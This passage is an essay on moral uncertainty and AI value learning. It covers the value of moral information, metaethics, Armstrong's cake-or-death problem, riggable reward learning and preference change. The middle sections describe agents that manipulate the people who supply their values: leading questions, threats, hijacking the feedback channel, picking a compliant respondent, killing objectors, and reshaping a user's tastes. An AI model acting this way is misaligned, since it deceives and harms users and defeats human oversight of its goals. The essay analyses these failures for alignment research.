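In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord calculate how much a decision-maker should pay for evidence on a moral question. They define "moral information" as anything, such as an argument, an experience or an intuition, that ought to change one's confidence in a basic moral claim. They assume that uncertainty about morality should affect decisions in the same way as uncertainty about facts, which other philosophers dispute. The value of information is then the expected value of the best decision with it minus that of the best decision without it, so information that could not change the decision is worth nothing.

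In their main example, a foundation has $10 million to give away. The money could provide the equivalent of 100,000 years of healthy human life if spent on malaria prevention, or move 380 million hens into cage-free barns if spent on campaigns against cages. The foundation's leader is 99% sure that moving the hens has no moral value, and gives a 1% chance to the view that each hen's improvement is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. On that view, the campaigns are worth 3.8 million healthy years. Their expected value is 1% of that, or 38,000, so she chooses malaria prevention.

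If she could learn the truth for certain, she would have a 1% chance of switching and gaining 3.7 million healthy years. Learning it is therefore worth 37,000 healthy years, which would cost $3.7 million to provide through malaria prevention. If she instead consults the philosophical literature, the value of doing so depends on how often the balance of arguments there favours the correct view.

| Reliability of the literature | Chance that it favours the hens | Probability that hens matter if it does | Value of consulting it |
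|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 10.8% | 8.3% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | 25.5% | 2.9% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | 30.4% | 2.3% | Nothing |

The evidence in the last row has no value for this decision because it cannot raise the probability that hens matter above 2.6%, the level at which she would change her mind. A single source has to be right at least about 73% of the time to have any value here.

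Several weaker sources can be worth more. Suppose she asks three independent people who are each right 70% of the time. About 3% of the time, all three would favour the hens, which would raise the probability that hens matter to 11%, enough to change her mind. Asking them is worth about $1 million. If all three follow the same policy, asking them is worth nothing, just as it is with a single source at 70%.

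These results depend on a reliability that nobody has measured. MacAskill and his co-authors suggest that people estimate it from experience, by counting how often moral study has justifiably changed their minds. They report the philosopher Christian Tarsney's objection that such changes might show overconfidence instead of learning, and reply that people are also too slow to give up moral views that are comfortable or widely shared. That may well be true, but deciding which changes were justified requires the moral knowledge that the foundation's leader wanted to buy.

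### If moral realism is false

So far, the discussion has assumed moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Feedback means something different on other views of morality.

According to simple subjectivism, when Alice says "health matters", she means only that she approves of health. The normative question then becomes a descriptive one, and her feedback is good evidence about it. She could still be wrong, for example by reporting the attitude she thinks she should have, but the assistant could check her behaviour for signs of this. Other raters' judgements would be evidence about their own attitudes, and about hers only where people tend to be alike. Simple subjectivism doesn't settle which attitude counts when Alice's Sunday and Monday attitudes conflict, and appealing to what she would approve of after reflection brings back the problem of choosing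 an idealisation procedure.

Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever results from applying a certain procedure to people's commitments. In one version, which Dale and Saad discuss, the procedure is fully informed reflection on the moral views people start with. Ratings then describe the starting point, and the AI has to work out where reflection would lead. Debunking arguments can still matter, because if people would stop believing that wasting food is always wrong once they knew how the belief evolved, then the belief is false on this view. In Christine Korsgaard's version, as *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains, anyone who acts at all is committed to the same basic moral principle. Raters' opinions are then testimony about an argument that anyone could in principle follow, like a mathematician's opinion about a proof, rather than inputs to the procedure.

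Expressivists think that a moral judgement expresses a desire or a similar attitude, not a belief. If so, a rater who endorses "health matters" is not reporting a fact, and it makes no sense to say that she is right 70% of the time. The assistant's own probability of one half is also hard to interpret. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that moral judgements vary both in how sure people are and in how important they think something is. Someone can doubt that autonomy is enormously valuable and be sure that pleasure is moderately valuable. A desire has only one strength, so it cannot represent both certainty and importance.

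One expressivist reply treats certainty as the strength of a desire to have a desire. MacAskill and his co-authors object that if a demon were going to harm your family unless you desired to keep your promises, you would badly want to have that desire, without being any surer that you have a reason to keep them. On James Lenman's more promising account, someone who wonders whether lying is wrong is wondering whether an improved version of themselves would disapprove of it. People can have ordinary degrees of belief about that, and their ratings would be evidence of what they expect their improved selves to think. But on Lenman's account, calling one version of a person "improved" expresses an attitude, so ratings cannot show that it is the correct version.

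Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are attempts to state facts, but think there are no moral facts. Williamson compares this to thinking that nobody is ever bewitched. If three villagers agree that a neighbour is bewitched, we learn something about the villagers but nothing about witchcraft. An AI that accepted error theory could still learn what Alice wants and help her get it, but it would stop asking whether her health matters regardless of what she wants.

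Ratings are unlikely to show which of these views is correct, because people would probably give much the same ratings whichever one is. Widespread agreement after long reflection among people who began with very different values might be some evidence for realism. But constructivists could also explain such agreement, and so could error theorists who thought human brains were sufficiently alike.

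### Vagueness that knowledge would not remove

Some questions about values might have no exact answer, even for an AI that knew which view was correct. Armstrong, who worked on the impossibility theorem, expects human values to remain partly vague even with complete knowledge of the universe, logic and human brains. He prefers to call this fuzziness instead of uncertainty. We can be uncertain whether 9,991 is prime or whether Alice likes pastry, but logic determines the first answer and her brain presumably determines the second. If nothing determines exactly how much her health should count against her pleasure, the assistant has no exact weight to estimate.

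Philosophers known as epistemicists would disagree, because they think every vague word has a sharp boundary that people cannot locate. The practical result for the assistant is still much the same. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* notes that, on this view, nobody may be better placed than anyone else to find the boundary. More ratings would show more precisely where people tend to draw the line, but not that it belongs there.

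Armstrong proposes that an AI should construct its own boundaries from human examples, as an image classifier does for cats and dogs, and keep whatever fuzziness remains. One critic objected that such an AI could forever spend vast resources on things that people might value but don't. Armstrong accepts that there would be a loss, but thinks it would be smaller than the loss from single-mindedly pursuing a precise set of values that turned out to be slightly wrong.

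## When the learner can change the answer

Alice can tell her assistant that she is allergic to nuts, or that it may spend €5 on her breakfast. She would have the allergy whatever she said, but the budget is €5 only because she said so. An assistant that would find its job easier with more money has a reason to get Alice to name a larger sum, but it has nothing to gain from a false belief about nuts. Feedback about values can likewise report a value that already exists or determine what the value is, and a designer who intends the first can easily build a system in which feedback does the second.

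### Cake or death

Armstrong's standard example, *Cake, or death!*, is named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent thinks that baking people cakes and killing them are equally likely to be the right thing to do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can first ask its programmer which is better, without penalty, and the answer will resolve its uncertainty.

A badly designed agent judges its future actions by its present values. If it asks, it will produce either one cake, which it now counts as 0.5, or three deaths, which it now counts as 1.5, so it expects 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths and expects 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The remedy is to judge each outcome by the values the agent would have in that outcome. Asking is then worth (1 + 3)/2, or 2, which is more than 1.5, so the agent asks.

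This remedy fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, the result is one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The agent changes its values when it hears an answer, but not when it predicts one. A child reasons the same way when he knows his mother would forbid another biscuit and takes it before she can say so.

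*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists ways such an agent could slant the answers it gets. It could ask people when they are tired, or ask leading questions. People tend to react differently to diverting a runaway train onto someone than to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar, so the agent could present whichever version supports the conclusion it wants. It could even threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers. It can also choose whom to ask. *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* describes a hundred people called Harry, who all answer "cake", and one Gertrude, who answers "death". If the agent finds killing easier than baking, it has a reason to find Gertrude and ask her.

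Ordinary evidence gives a learner no such opportunity. Suppose the assistant gives even odds to Alice preferring the pastry. A purchase would raise the probability to 0.73 and a morning without one would lower it to 0.27. The assistant expects each to happen half the time, so its future probabilities average 0.5, which is where it started. It can expect to learn something, but it can't expect to learn that she prefers the pastry. Armstrong requires the same of values, and calls this "conservation of expected ethics". For every action a and every candidate utility function u,

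E[P(u is correct | a)] = P(u is correct)

*Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* explains that an agent that meets this kind of condition values cake as soon as it knows a human would answer "cake", whether or not it asks.

The condition is not enough, because some statements mix facts with values. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. If it learns nothing about values, it makes three of the easier thing, for an expected value of 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the harder option is right, it makes one of those, for a value of 1. It would therefore avoid the source, even though listening leaves the probability of cake at one half. Armstrong's final condition requires the equality to hold given any fact, such as "deaths are easier". He admits that it isn't clear how to design an agent that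 satisfies this condition, and that it may be too strong to be useful.

### Learning a fact or following a ruling

A reader commenting on Armstrong's 2014 post *Proper value learning through indifference* doubted that any of this was necessary. The reader argued that an AI could simply have beliefs about what is really valuable and update them on evidence. It then couldn't distort the results, just as people can't change physical facts by managing the news. Armstrong replied that this goes disastrously wrong if the updating rule is that something is bad if and only if a human says it is, because the AI could then prevent anything from being bad by killing everyone who might object. The reader answered that a Bayesian can't distort facts by managing the news, "except for facts which actually depend on the news".

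That exception shows what is wrong with the rule, which is that there is no fact about whether something is bad until somebody speaks, so the AI isn't learning such a fact. The reader preferred a model in which not wanting something leads people to call it bad. In that model, if the AI frightens someone into approving, the fear explains the approval, so the AI learns nothing about what they want.

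Suppose Alice answers a neutral question about breakfast correctly 80% of the time. If she says she prefers the pastry, the odds that she does rise fourfold. But if the assistant asks, "You'd like your usual pastry, wouldn't you?", she says yes 95% of the time whatever she prefers, so a yes should leave the odds unchanged. An assistant can rig the result if it uses one model of Alice to predict the 95% and another to interpret her answer as if the question were neutral. Starting from even odds, it expects the leading question to raise its probability that she prefers the pastry to 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.77. If pastries are easier to order, the assistant gains by asking that question.

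Using one model for both purposes removes the incentive, but only to the extent that the assistant understands how pressure affects people. Another commenter thought it might be hard to tell where in someone's mind an intervention takes effect. The first commenter replied that developers do not need to define pressure precisely, because describing one environment free of it would be enough.

Developers may still want an AI that follows rulings. According to another comment on the post, nobody may be able to define what an early AI should be learning about, but it is easy to give the AI an input field that the programmers control. The programmers can then correct their mistakes, but the AI may be able to influence what they enter.

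An AI can manipulate even the definition of a word. *Learning values versus learning knowledge* uses the example of chocolate bars. An AI that only has to understand people who mention chocolate bars does best with an accurate concept. But if it has to produce them and fill in an incomplete definition itself, it does best with a concept that is easy to satisfy, such as any collection of more than one atom. A commenter called the example rigged, since nobody has to build an AI that understands "chocolate bar" in conversation and ignores that understanding when it acts. That is a fair objection to the claim that such failures are inevitable. The post's author replied that something still has to make the AI act on the accurate concept, and that nobody had yet suggested how to do that.

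### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give formal definitions of these ideas. An agent acts and observes for a fixed number of steps, and its history, h, is the record of everything it did and saw. A reward-learning process, ρ, is any rule that gives each reward function R a probability once the history is complete:

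P(R | h, ρ)

Asking Alice fits this definition, but so does letting the assistant write down whatever reward it likes.

A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on the environment, μ, and the history merely helps the agent find out which environment it is in. Formally, there is a fixed rule η that gives each reward function a probability in each environment, and

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h)

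where the sum runs over the possible environments. A process is unriggable if the agent can't shift the reward function it expects to learn. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. Then the sum over histories

Σ P(h | π) e(h)

has to be the same for every policy π, from any point in the history onwards.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The agent updates its beliefs about the environment by Bayes' rule, so its future probabilities average out to its present ones however it acts:

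Σ P(h | π) P(μ | h) = P(μ)

The expected reward function is a weighted sum of these probabilities. The weights come from η, which the agent can't affect, so the sum doesn't depend on the agent's policy.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, whichever the first parent it asks recommends.

| What the child believes | What it expects to learn | Kind of process |
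|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on either career | Even odds, whichever parent it asks | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, independently | Even odds, whichever parent it asks | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker from the mother, doctor from the father | Riggable |

When the parents' answers are independent, the child can't change the odds of any career by choosing which parent to ask. But if the parents would in fact disagree, which parent the child asks determines its career, and no fact about the world settles that career beforehand.

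An agent can exploit even that much influence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. It still has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

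A partial converse also holds. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected rewards, and therefore the same best behaviour, if the set of possible environments is large enough. For the child whose parents answer independently, if both would say "banker", the constructed reward is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The expected rewards still match, but neither parent recommended this combination. So an unriggable learner behaves as if it were learning some fact, though not necessarily one that anyone cares about.

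Uninfluenceability doesn't guarantee a sensible target either. An assistant that is certain from the start that its reward is the number of times Alice smiles can't influence its reward function, but it could still drug her coffee to make her smile more.

### What an agent will pay to rig its reward

Suppose the assistant orders Alice's breakfast and sorts her email every morning, and her answer to a question decides which of the two jobs counts. Its work scores 10 if breakfast counts and 1 if the email does. An honest question has even odds of either answer, so it is worth

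0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

A slanted question always gets the answer "breakfast" and is worth 10. The assistant would give up anything less than 4.5 to ask it. Suppose slanting the question takes time away from both jobs, which lowers its value by 1.

| Question | Score if breakfast counts | Score if email counts | Value as the assistant calculates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Slanted | 9 | 0 | 9 |

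The assistant asks the slanted question even though the honest one would give a better score whichever job counts. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does this, and that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the candidate rewards would make the agent do it. So a riggable process may cause no such loss with its current rewards, but start causing it when developers change them.

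*This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* applies the argument to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a form of assistance game in which a person and an AI share a reward function that only the person knows. Suppose a robot should deliver something to a person's home or office, depending on what the person says when asked, and delivering to the office would take more energy. The robot will then make the person say "home" if it can. The argument works if the reward is defined by what the person says, but not if the person had a preference before the robot asked and the robot treats the answer as evidence of it.

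### Asking what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose to fix a riggable process by defining the reward as what people would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. They use an envelope as an example. An agent that has to maximise the reward someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't change its target. If the target is whatever reward the envelope contains an hour from now, the agent can write its own. If the target is the reward someone *would have* written by then had nobody turned the agent on, the agent can still put a message in the envelope, but it learns nothing about its target from that message.

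In symbols, with π₀ as the default policy, each environment now determines the probability of each reward function:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

If the default is to ask Alice the honest question, the assistant gains nothing from the slanted one. Her answer to the honest question would have had even odds, and those odds apply whatever the assistant actually asks. The slanted question is therefore worth 5.5 − 1 = 4.5, so the assistant asks the honest one.

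The researchers compared the two designs in a small simulated grid. The agent could collect money, for a reward of 10 if banking was the right career, or a stethoscope, for a reward of 1 if medicine was. Each move subtracted 0.1, and the father stood nearer than the mother. The default policy was to go and ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

| What the agent believed | Ordinary learner | True reward | Repaired learner | True reward |
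|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother would say banker, father doctor | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | Took the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both would say doctor | Asked nobody and took the money | −0.1 | Took the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| Any combination equally likely | Asked the father and did as he said | 2.45 | Asked the mother and did as she said | 5.0 |

When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary learner gave itself a score of 4.9, because its values stayed evenly split as long as it asked nobody. These results illustrate the theory but are weak evidence for the repair, because the researchers scored both learners by the mother's answer, which only one of them targeted.

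The repair has drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so developers would have to get a lot right in advance, including the definitions of "asking" and "parent". They would also have to choose the default. Asking Alice at the bakery counter and asking her on Sunday evening both give uninfluenceable processes, but they may lead to different breakfasts, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either. The assistant also has to predict an answer that Alice may never give, and that prediction is hard to check for the same reasons as the output of a long idealisation procedure.

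Armstrong's earlier proposal lets people go on correcting the agent. In *Proper value learning through indifference*, whenever the agent's objective changes from u to v, it receives constants that cancel whatever it stood to gain or lose:

new objective = v − E(v | change) + E(u | no change)

If the AI expected 3 from keeping the old objective and expects 10 from the new one, then after the change it expects 10 − 10 + 3 = 3. It therefore has no reason to resist the change or to bring it about. But it also has no reason to prepare for the change, and would sacrifice anything it will value later for a slight gain by its present values. One commenter complained that such an AI isn't trying to learn values, and merely holds still while people force-feed them to it. That seems right, but an AI that doesn't resist the change may still be useful when its first objective is probably wrong.

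### When Alice herself changes

An assistant can also change what Alice wants. If it orders her pastries for a month and she comes to love them, she is telling the truth when she says so, and checking for leading questions won't reveal a problem. The argument that a Bayesian can't change facts by influencing the evidence it receives doesn't rule this out, because the assistant has changed her actual preferences.

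*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that preferences often form in this way. After choosing between two options, people tend to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. People also like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people what they prefer is itself an intervention. This psychological claim about how preferences arise doesn't depend on the constructivist view of moral truth.

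Suppose Alice starts indifferent between a croissant and a bun, and each time she eats one, its reward rises by 0.5 relative to the other. If the assistant orders croissants for five mornings, the difference is 2.5, and under the Boltzmann-rational model she would then choose a croissant 92% of the time. If it orders buns instead, she would choose a bun 92% of the time. In either case, the assistant could check its estimate against her choices and find it accurate.

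An assistant that knows it has this effect must decide which of Alice's preferences to serve. Suppose it is planning her breakfasts for two months. She now rates a month of fruit at 6 and a month of pastries at 2, but after a month of pastries, she would rate each month of pastries at 11.

| Preferences used to score the plan | Two months of fruit | Two months of pastries |
|---|---|---|
| Those she starts with | 12 | 4 |
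| Those she has in each month | 12 | 13 |
| Those she ends with | 12 | 22 |

If the assistant maximises her satisfaction as she experiences it, it has a reason to change her tastes, even though she would object today. If it uses the preferences she starts with, it will leave her tastes alone but also ignore any good reasons she later acquires for changing them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues (2024) model this choice by letting the AI's actions alter the person's reward function. They compare eight definitions of what the AI should aim for and find that each either permits influence that people would not want or makes the AI too cautious.

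Kanwal and Tran propose that developers should govern how people's preferences develop, instead of only trying to satisfy them. They want the changes to be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. These aims are reasonable, but someone has to set the standard for each. The person's own approval may not be enough, since guests who leave the anti-sugar retreat approve of what it did to them. Kanwal and Tran also note that societies deliberately shape some preferences, through moral education and campaigns against smoking, so a ban on all influence would exclude changes that many people welcome.

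How much an assistant changes people is a descriptive question that experiments can address. Kanwal and Tran cite one in which simple software agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network, and cooperation rose overall. A company could randomly vary what its assistant recommends, as Hewitt and colleagues varied chatbot conversations, and compare people's preferences some months later. The comparison would show how much the assistant had changed users' preferences, but the company would still have to judge which changes were acceptable.

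The default-policy repair is one way to avoid that judgement. The assistant could serve the preferences Alice would have had without it, which it cannot influence. But suppose it once ordered her green tea by mistake, and she has happily drunk it every morning since. Under this rule, the assistant would go back to ordering coffee, because that is what Alice would want if she had never tasted the tea.

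## Where descriptive and normative questions mix

The assistant may know that Alice loves green tea, that she would still be drinking coffee if not for its mistake, and how she feels about both facts, but it still has to decide which taste to serve. A doubt about her nut allergy is different, because a blood test would settle it. This suggests sorting doubts about values by whether better measurement would settle them. If researchers with an unlimited budget could record everything Alice does, scan her brain and find out what she would choose under any conditions they specified, the doubts their findings settled would be descriptive or modal, and any that remained would be normative.

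The criterion works well on easy cases, such as whether Alice prefers buns to croissants. It is less reliable when a question that sounds factual contains a normative one.

### Does a utility function fit at all?

The learners described so far assign probabilities to different reward functions, on the assumption that one of them is right. They give zero probability to the possibility that no reward function represents what Alice values, and observing more of her breakfasts cannot raise it. *The Specification Trap* calls the assumption that human values take the form of a utility function a normative commitment disguised as a modelling choice.

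*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes several ways the assumption could be false of a person. If Alice has promised to bring croissants on Friday, a reward function over states and actions cannot account for the promise unless the description of the state includes it. A utility function also ranks every pair of options, but people may have "preferential gaps", where they neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. The paper's example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

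Researchers can test whether Alice's preferences have such gaps. If a croissant and a fruit salad are equally good to her, taking ten cents off either one should make her choose it. If she is torn between pleasure and health, ten cents will probably make no difference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites empirical work showing that some people's preferences are incomplete.

The usual data conceal this, because companies ask raters to pick one of two answers. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) points out that standard methods learn only from clear preferences, and treats "incomparability" as a further kind of feedback. Benavoli and colleagues show what happens when a rational person has to choose between options she can't compare. In their model she has two utility functions and combines them with a weight that varies a little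 from one choice to the next. Suppose Alice scores her options like this:

| Option | Taste | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh croissant | 8 | 2 |
| Fruit salad | 3 | 7 |
| Slightly stale croissant | 7.5 | 1.5 |

Her weight on taste averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and health gets the rest. She prefers the fresh croissant to the fruit salad whenever her weight on taste is above 0.5, which happens on about 69% of mornings. The fresh croissant's average lead over the fruit salad is 0.5. Its lead over the stale croissant is also 0.5, but it is better on both taste and health, so she always picks it. A learner that assumes one utility function and constant noise can't fit both rates, because the same lead should then produce the same rate of choice. It will also treat her fruit salad choices as mistakes, although none of them were.

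A learner can avoid this error if people are allowed to keep both options. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two hidden utility functions who kept both options whenever each was better on one of the functions. From 100 choices among 60 options, the learner recovered both functions, apart from changes of scale that don't affect the choices. This is a good reply to *The Specification Trap*, because a learner can include incomplete preferences among its hypotheses and check whether they fit the data.

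The wider format is still an assumption. Benavoli and colleagues assume that a rational agent must, at a minimum, make the same choice from a menu whether it chooses in stages or all at once. A polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks this rule. Offered a small, a medium and a large slice together, she takes the medium one. If she first chooses between the small and medium slices, she keeps the small one, and then chooses it again over the large one. Researchers could observe this, but a learner would misread it unless someone had allowed for politeness.

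*The Specification Trap* accepts that incomplete orderings are an improvement but argues that they only postpone the problem. The assistant still has to order something, so when Alice's preferences have a gap, it must apply a weighting of its own, choose arbitrarily or ask her. The paper follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that no correct weighting exists.

Measurement can therefore show whether Alice has a gap in her preferences, but not what the assistant should do about it. The paper goes too far when it says that Berlin's view proves the utility-function assumption false. Even if pleasure and health have no common measure, Alice might settle every conflict between them without hesitation, and then her preferences would be complete. Berlin's view concerns whether her way of settling them is right, and data about her choices can show only how she settles them.

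### Whose preferences count

Suppose researchers have measured everyone's preferences exactly, including their strength, on a scale that allows comparisons between people. This would remove the obstacle posed by Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system can turn individual rankings into a satisfactory group ranking. Eckersley (2019) points out in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that the theorem depends partly on the assumption that preferences can't be compared across people. But an AI with these measurements would still need to know whose preferences to include and how much weight to give each person.

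*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that a system is aligned only relative to some principal. It can serve the "shareholders" who build, sell or use it while failing the "stakeholders" whom it affects. One of LaCroix's examples is software that uses records of past arrests to predict where crime will happen. Those records partly reflect where the police have patrolled, so the software sends officers back to the same districts, where they make more arrests.

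The measurement criterion separates two problems in this example. Arrests are a poor measure of crime, and better data, perhaps from surveys of victims, would help. But even perfect crime data would not determine how much the residents of those districts should count as principals alongside the police. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of governance, and that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve that. Appealing to shared human values doesn't avoid the question, because as the number of principals grows, what they all agree on shrinks to abstractions such as fairness and welfare, which are too vague to guide a system.

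Eckersley shows that difficulties remain even if everyone counts equally and their welfare is known exactly. One of his examples uses four conditions from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, each of which many people find plausible. It starts with 1,000 people who each have a welfare of 100.

1. Make them slightly happier and add a great many people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are just worth living. This doesn't make things worse.
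2. Give everyone a welfare of 2 instead. If enough people were added, the equal population is at least as good.
3. Raise everyone to 3, which is better.
4. Some population with very high welfare, say the original 1,000, is at least as good as any population with very low welfare, however large.

The first three steps imply that the final population is better than the original, but the fourth implies that the original is at least as good as the final one. So no complete ranking satisfies all four conditions.

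Eckersley proposes that an AI should be uncertain about its objective in such cases, and proves a minimum for that uncertainty. If the AI may treat some outcomes as incomparable, it must leave the comparisons in at least two of the four conditions undecided, because any three conditions together settle the comparison in the fourth. The AI could instead spread probability over complete rankings. Every such ranking breaks at least one condition, so the probabilities of breaking each condition add up to at least 1. With n conditions in the circle, at least one therefore has a probability of 1/n or more of being broken, which is 25% here.

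Eckersley thinks learning from feedback doesn't help, because supervisors who share these intuitions will express the same conflict in their pairwise choices. More ratings would measure the conflict more precisely without resolving it. The theorems don't force an AI to remain uncertain, however, since it could reject the fourth condition outright and satisfy the other three. The theorems are also about which populations are better, so they don't directly cover how to weigh Alice against her colleagues. But they show that an exact record of everyone's welfare can leave open how to rank outcomes.

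One response is to ask people for the weights. In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) tried something like this with data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. For each of 51,122 people who had completed all 13 dilemmas, they calculated how often the person's choices fitted each of six ethical principles, such as saving the most human lives or sparing pedestrians who are crossing legally. They then averaged the results and gave each principle a proportional share of 100 seats in an imaginary parliament, which voted on what the car should do.

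The Borda count seemed to respect more principles on average than the other voting rules, but Kuilman and colleagues do not claim it is better, because the results depend heavily on how they formulated the principles. For the principle of saving the most years of life, they assumed that children are 10, adults 35 and seniors 60, and that everyone lives to 85, so one child counts as much as three seniors. They left out virtue ethics because it is hard to formalise. They also gave every respondent the same influence on the average, which is a choice of weights too.

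If we ask people to make that choice as well, the same question arises about how to use their answers. Suppose a town's residents are 60% drivers, 20% cyclists and 20% pedestrians. The drivers want a car to give its passengers a weight of 0.8 and people outside a weight of 0.2, while the other two groups want the reverse.

| How the town counts opinions | Average weight on passengers | Rule the town then votes for |
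|---|---|---|
| Each person equally | 0.56 | Each person equally, by 60% to 40% |
| Each group equally | 0.40 | Each group equally, by two groups to one |

Each rule wins if the town uses that rule to count the votes. A survey could record all these opinions perfectly and still not determine whether passengers or people outside should come first. The survey would settle the practical question if every reasonable way of counting gave the same answer, so it is worth trying several before arguing about which is right. *Position* (2026) proposes instead that some standards should be non-negotiable, even though they would overrule many preferences people have. Someone then has to decide what those standards are.

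### When a factual doubt rests on a moral one

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord treated moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty when they put a value on moral information. Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, calls their opponents "Excluders". Excluders think that what a person ought to do depends on her uncertainty about the facts but not about morality. One of their reasons is that people are to blame for moral errors in a way they are not for factual ones. A designer might like this view because it would let an AI learn the facts about people while leaving its moral uncertainty out of its decisions.

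Robinson examines whether descriptive and normative uncertainty can be separated. In one of her cases, someone has to deliver an urgent message to Zoe, who has good moral judgement and spends every Saturday on whatever cause she judges worthiest. She is probably at a homeless shelter if relieving poverty matters most, and probably helping her new neighbours move in if relationships matter most. The messenger can reach only one of these places in time.

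Suppose the messenger gives a probability of 0.4 to the view that poverty matters most, and thinks Zoe acts on the correct view 90% of the time. The probability that she is at the shelter is then

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

so the messenger should go to the neighbours' house. If the messenger gave the first view a probability of 0.6, the result would be 0.58 and the shelter would be the better choice. Where Zoe is standing is a plain fact, but the messenger's estimate of it comes from a moral opinion. An Excluder who lets the first uncertainty count seems to have let in the second.

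An AI that predicts people's considered views could be in the same position. If it thinks long reflection tends to lead people to moral truths, its forecast of what Alice will value in ten years depends on what it thinks those truths are.

Robinson argues that Excluders can still defend their view by saying that an uncertainty is relevant only if the best procedure for making the decision refers to it. The messenger's procedure is to go wherever Zoe is most likely to be, and it doesn't refer to moral theories. This reply seems sound, but Excluders who use it have to admit that a change in someone's moral confidence can change what she ought to do.

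The measurement criterion handles Zoe's case well, since finding her would end the doubt, but it fails in another of Robinson's cases. Tia has to decide whether to let doctors inject her small child with a serum that will double the child's intelligence, and she is unsure whether this is morally permissible. She believes that a superintelligent AI knows everything and answers every question truthfully. If Tia knew all the descriptive facts, including what this AI would say, she would know whether to allow the injection. The criterion therefore classifies her doubt as descriptive, which Robinson calls absurd.

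To fix this, Robinson sets aside any descriptive fact that Tia would be sure of if she knew the moral truth, then asks whether the remaining facts would settle her doubt. One fact set aside is what the AI would say. Without that fact, Tia's doubt remains, so her doubt is normative. Robinson doesn't set aside Zoe's location, because even someone who knew which cause was worthiest couldn't be certain that Zoe had gone there.

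The repair works only if some doubt remains about whether Zoe follows the correct view. If she always followed it, knowing the moral truth would reveal where she was. Taken literally, the test would then set her location aside and class the messenger's problem as normative, even though a phone call to Zoe would still solve it. It may be better to ask why the fact matters. The messenger needs to know where Zoe is to get the message to her, whereas Tia cares about the AI's answer only as a sign of what is right.

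Ratings can serve either purpose. Alice's rating of a breakfast measures how much she likes it, which may be what the assistant wants to know. But when a panel rates a moral claim, the assistant may treat the panel's verdict the way Tia treats the AI's answer. The moral question then seems measurable only because the assistant already trusts the panel.

Robinson takes a further case from MacAskill and Ord, in which a person can't tell whether her doubt is factual or moral. Sophie is sure that it is wrong to eat any animal that is a person in the morally relevant sense, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether she is unsure because she lacks facts about what chickens experience or because she doesn't know what makes something a person. Suppose eating a chicken has a value of 2 if chickens are not persons and −10 if they are. If her doubt is factual,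 eating one has an expected value of −4, so she shouldn't do it. If her doubt is moral, Excluders ignore it and use the true answer, so on their view she may eat the chicken if chickens are not in fact persons.

MacAskill and Ord find it bizarre that Sophie might have reason to spend a lot on finding out which kind of doubt she has. Robinson replies that people sometimes do have reason to investigate their own uncertainty, and that such an odd result doesn't refute the view. The measurement criterion gives Sophie a practical way to begin, since she can read what biologists know about chickens and see how much of her doubt is left.

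### Words that describe and judge

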